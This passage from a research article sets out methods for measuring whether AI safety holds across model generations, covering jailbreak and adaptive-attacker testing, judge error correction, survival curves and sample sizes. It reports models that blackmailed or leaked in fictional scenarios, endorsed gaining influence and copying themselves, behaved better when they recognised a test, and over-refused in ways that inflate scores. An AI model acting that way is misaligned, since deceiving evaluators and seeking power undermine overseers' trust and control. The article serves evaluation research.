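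Correlations with capability were also unstable. Across 21 models, more capable ones more often chose to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios ($\rho=-0.44$ between capability and avoiding these actions). With 40 models the correlation shrank to −0.16, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was 0.08 across the 21 models and 0.34 across the 40.

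Among models from the same company, the correlations averaged −0.14 for the fictional scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Models from different companies could have similar exam results but very different safety scores, which makes any single correlation across companies hard to interpret. These differences are consistent with the tests of successive releases, which found persistence within model families.

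One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, may overstate the safety of less capable models. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models, 0.89 out of 1, while GPT-4o scored 0.47. But Llama was among the worst at resisting instructions planted by an attacker, scoring 0.32 to GPT-4o's 0.90, so its AgentHarm score may largely reflect tasks it couldn't do.

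### Following the gap between two tests

A correlation across unrelated models can't show how a property changes as one kind of model grows. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models for this purpose, 85 on each of three collections of text. Instead of following one error rate, they followed the ratio between two:

$$G(F)=\frac{E_{\text{test}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)}=\gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

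$F$ is training compute, $\gamma$ sets the initial gap, and $\Delta\beta$ sets how the gap changes. If $\Delta\beta$ is negative, the test improves faster than the baseline and the gap narrows.

On one collection, error on science questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute grew from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, while error on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. (These are prediction errors, not percentages.) The ratio fell from 1.29 to 1.03, so

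$$\Delta\beta=\frac{\log_{10}(1.03/1.29)}{2}\approx-0.05$$

and each tenfold increase in compute cut the ratio by about 10%. Gaps didn't always narrow. Models improved on every regional variety of English tested, but fell further behind on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English relative to American English.

The same calculation could compare long conversations with single messages. Suppose the failure rate on single messages falls from 10% to 2% as a model family grows, and the rate in long conversations falls from 20% to 8%. Refusal is preserved in both settings, but the ratio of the long-conversation rate to the single-message rate doubles from 2 to 4. A developer who reported only the single-message rate would overstate progress more with each generation.

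Held and colleagues also applied the method to questions about risky behaviour. With more training compute, models increasingly endorsed statements about improving themselves, gaining influence and copying themselves, while endorsement of scheming and of resisting correction stayed flat or fell. This is weak evidence about assistants because the models had no post-training and the test measured agreement with statements, not actions. The largest models also used only $10^{20}$ FLOPs of training compute. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, performance on prompt injection began to decline only at about ten times that amount, so a trend fitted to small models can miss a later reversal.

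### Scoring accuracy and danger on the same cases

Another way to separate safety from capability is to measure both on the same questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using a method they call SaFE-Scale. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement.

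The researchers also counted confident dangerous errors, in which a model chose a harmful option and kept giving nearly the same answer when asked repeatedly. The table shows five of the conditions. Its fourth column can be calculated from the second and third.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of all errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
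| The question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
| Articles from a simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |
| As many search results as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% | 6.0% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |

Wind and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that safety didn't track accuracy. The high-risk share of errors stayed between 40% and 47%, so dangerous errors mostly fell when errors in general fell. The clearest exception is the step from the simple search to the multi-step one, where accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but high-risk errors rose by 0.7 and confident dangerous errors by 2.3. An accuracy score alone would have missed both increases.

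In the study, the condition also accounted for far more of the variation in high-risk errors (45%) than the model family did (8%). Part of that difference comes from the choice of conditions, since the clinicians who wrote the explanations knew the right answers. The study does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training.

The design would still work well for other safety properties. For example, each of an agent's tasks could have one score for completion and another for staying within limits. Publishing the share of failures that are dangerous would show whether a new model fails less often, less dangerously, or both.

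### Old attacks and stronger attackers

Even when every generation is tested on the same prompts, a low failure rate may not show that a newer model is safer. The model may have learned public prompts in training, as Wedd suspected of Qwen3 8B. Attacks tailored to an earlier model may also fail on a newer one, as they usually did between generations of Gemma.

A remedy is to keep part of the test private and reword the public requests without changing their meaning. If a model refuses the public wording but complies with the new one, it has probably learned the wording. Even the private part is useful only for a limited time, since a company can see the prompts that testers send to its service.

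The test also needs an attacker that adapts, with the same number of attempts and computing budget for each target. Last year's attacker shows whether a new model is harder to break with existing tools. To see whether refusal keeps up with stronger attackers, which is the question behind the capability-gap curve, the attacker has to improve along with the target. A study should report both results, because a new model can do better than its predecessor against the old attacker but worse against the improved one.

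### Judges and over-refusal

In the Gemma study, the attack success rate depended heavily on what counted as a success. Mitra originally counted every reply that wasn't a refusal, which gave a rate of 68.7% against Gemma 3. Requiring the reply to be harmful as well lowered it to 33.7%. For old attacks replayed on Gemma 3, the same change lowered the rate from about 45% to 4.5–6.7%. The order of the four generations was the same under both definitions.

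Two judge models agreed 96% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but their agreement on whether it was harmful was barely better than chance ($\kappa=0.15$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample makes this agreement look worse than it is, because of the 52 replies Mitra checked, the first judge had labelled 46 harmful. When nearly all cases fall into one category, $\kappa$ tends to be low even if the judges often agree.

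To correct for a judge's mistakes, people can label a random sample of replies from each model. If $m$ is the measured failure rate, the estimated true rate is

$$\alpha=\frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are again the shares of real failures and of safe replies that the judge flags. Suppose a judge reports 15% for both an old and a new model and catches 90% of failures in each. If it wrongly flags 5% of the old model's safe replies and 10% of the new one's, the true rates are about 12% and 6%. The new model is about twice as safe, and the uncorrected scores hide it.

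Over-refusal can distort a score in a similar way. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

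$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With $\pi=0.527$ this is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models. If we average accuracy on safe records with accuracy on unsafe records, the same program scores 50%, no better than guessing. A refusal test can avoid the problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it and reporting both failure rates.

### Evaluation awareness

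A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues in which the ability to recognise tests grew with model size. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

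Models' awareness of being tested varies with the setting. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found signs of it in 19% of single-turn episodes but only 6% of those in which the model acted and saw the results. Most of these signs came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed such signs, compared with 39% of its other episodes.

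If awareness caused that difference, it could create a false trend. A model that recognised 6% of tests would have a measured failure rate of about 38%. An otherwise identical successor that recognised half of them would have a measured rate of 31.5%, even though it would fail just as often in real use.

The difference may instead arise because the most artificial scenarios are both the easiest for models to recognise and the easiest to handle safely. In one *SayDo* episode, a model suspected that it was in an evaluation where it was expected to carry out an unsafe instruction, and it carried the instruction out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

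Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models are aware. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the remarks extremely rare in its tests and warns that a model may be aware without writing it down. Some companies also show little or none of their models' reasoning, so the counts aren't comparable between developers.

A study of successive generations should still rate every transcript for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) has a 1-to-7 scale that separates a hedged suspicion from a confident recognition. Researchers can then check whether an improvement also appears in transcripts where the model shows no awareness of the test. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also suppress its recognition of the test. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave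 differently under testing, and it then behaved as it did with real users.

### Failure by turn as a survival curve

Conversations of different lengths give a model different numbers of chances to fail. A survival curve, which medical researchers use to follow patients over time, deals with this by showing the share of conversations that have had no failure up to each turn. If $n_k$ conversations reach turn $k$ without a failure and $d_k$ of them fail there, the share still safe after turn $t$ is

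$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right)$$

This formula also handles conversations that end early. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at the first turn and 40 then break off because of a technical fault. Of the 50 that continue, 10 fail at the second turn. The share still safe is $0.9\times0.8=72\%$. Counting the 40 broken conversations as safe would give 80%. (The formula assumes that conversations don't break off for reasons related to safety. If an attacker gives up because the model keeps refusing, the remaining conversations are unusually dangerous ones.)

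The curve can reveal a difference that a single figure hides. In this invented example, one model has a 5% chance of failing at every turn, while another never fails in the first five turns and then has a 10% chance at each:

| Share still safe after | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady risk | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Risk that starts late | 100% | 59% | 21% |

The two models would score equally on a ten-turn test. The second would score much higher on a five-turn test, even though it does much worse in long conversations. Because the curve stops at the first failure, researchers should separately record how often a model returns to refusing afterwards.

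### A protocol

These remedies fit together into one procedure:

1. Define the failure, the maximum number of turns and the smallest increase that would matter before running anything. Otherwise it is too easy to choose the measure that shows a trend.
2. Measure every model's capability on the same set of benchmarks and under the same settings.
3. Choose matched checkpoints, meaning saved versions of a model that differ in one ability and as little else as possible. A reasoning mode that one can switch off is the easiest case. To study coherence, developers could train two copies of a model on the same safety data and give only one of them extra practice at following long, harmless conversations. A separate harmless test should confirm that the ability really differs.
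4. Run a frozen test, with private prompts and fixed scripts, on every model.
5. Run an adaptive test with an older attacker and a current one, each with a fixed budget.
6. Record the outcome at every turn and plot survival curves. Include single harmful requests and harmless conversations of the same length as controls.
7. Have people label a sample of each model's replies, and correct the judge's results.
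8. Test matching harmless requests, and rate the transcripts for evaluation awareness.
9. Repeat the whole procedure, including any search for attacks, and publish an interval around each difference.

Comparing two models reliably requires repeating the whole search. With three searches per model, as in the Gemma study, even complete separation between two models would arise by chance 10% of the time. More searches would have lowered that figure, to 2.9% with four per model and 0.8% with five, but more attacks within each search would not have.

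### How many conversations are enough

Suppose an old model fails in 10% of conversations and a new one in 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

conversations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With $p_1=0.10$ and $p_2=0.15$,

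$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.09+0.1275)}{0.0025}\approx683$$

A slightly more precise version of the formula gives 686, so about 690 conversations per model is a reasonable target. With Cisco's sample of roughly 466 attacks per model, the test would detect this difference a little under two-thirds of the time.

The number of conversations needed grows quickly as the difference between failure rates shrinks. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 12% one takes more than 3,800 conversations per model. Testing whether an ability raises multi-turn failures more than single-turn failures means comparing two differences, so it takes about twice as many conversations per condition as a simple comparison.

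All these figures assume independent conversations. Ten conversations about the same scenario tell us less than ten about different ones. If $m$ is the number of conversations per scenario and $r$ the correlation between their outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)r$$

With ten conversations per scenario and a correlation of 0.3 between them, 690 conversations give only as much information as about 186 independent ones, a reduction by a factor of 3.7. Failures do cluster in particular cases. In the radiology study, the 15 most dangerous questions led between 53% and 97% of the models to a high-risk error when the models had only the question. Testing both models on the same scenarios recovers some of the lost precision, because each scenario's difficulty affects both. Using many scenarios with few repeats of each helps more.

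Finding no difference between two models doesn't show that a property is preserved. If the models each fail in 10% of 690 independent conversations, the 95% interval for the change in failure rate runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points. That is good evidence against a rise of five points, but it can't rule out a rise of one.

### How published studies compare

Each study below carries out part of this protocol well.

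| Study | Useful feature | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra | Original requests and new searches on four generations | Only three searches per model |
| Conley and Chang | Single-turn and multi-turn tests of 15 models, one of them with reasoning on and off | No failure rates by turn |
| Salmani and Lewis | Safety of each reply over long conversations | Two harmful goals, and a different attacker for each model |
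| Asif and colleagues | Adaptive attacker, legitimate tasks and up to ten runs per case | No attackers of increasing strength |
| Ford and colleagues | The same 726 prompts and human raters on two generations | No harmless requests, and the raters changed |
| Wind and colleagues | Accuracy and danger scored on the same questions | No conversations, and no control for differences in training |

For agents, the benchmark by Asif and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of whether reasoning weakens resistance to pressure. Adding a stronger attacker and running the same models with reasoning on and off would make it one.

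For chat models, the number of conversations needed is not the main obstacle. Running one frozen and one adaptive test on each of two checkpoints, with 690 conversations per test, takes 2,760 conversations. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each model on each goal. Spreading a similar number over several hundred harmful goals would reveal far more about refusal in general, though someone would have to write those goals and check the judge's decisions on them.
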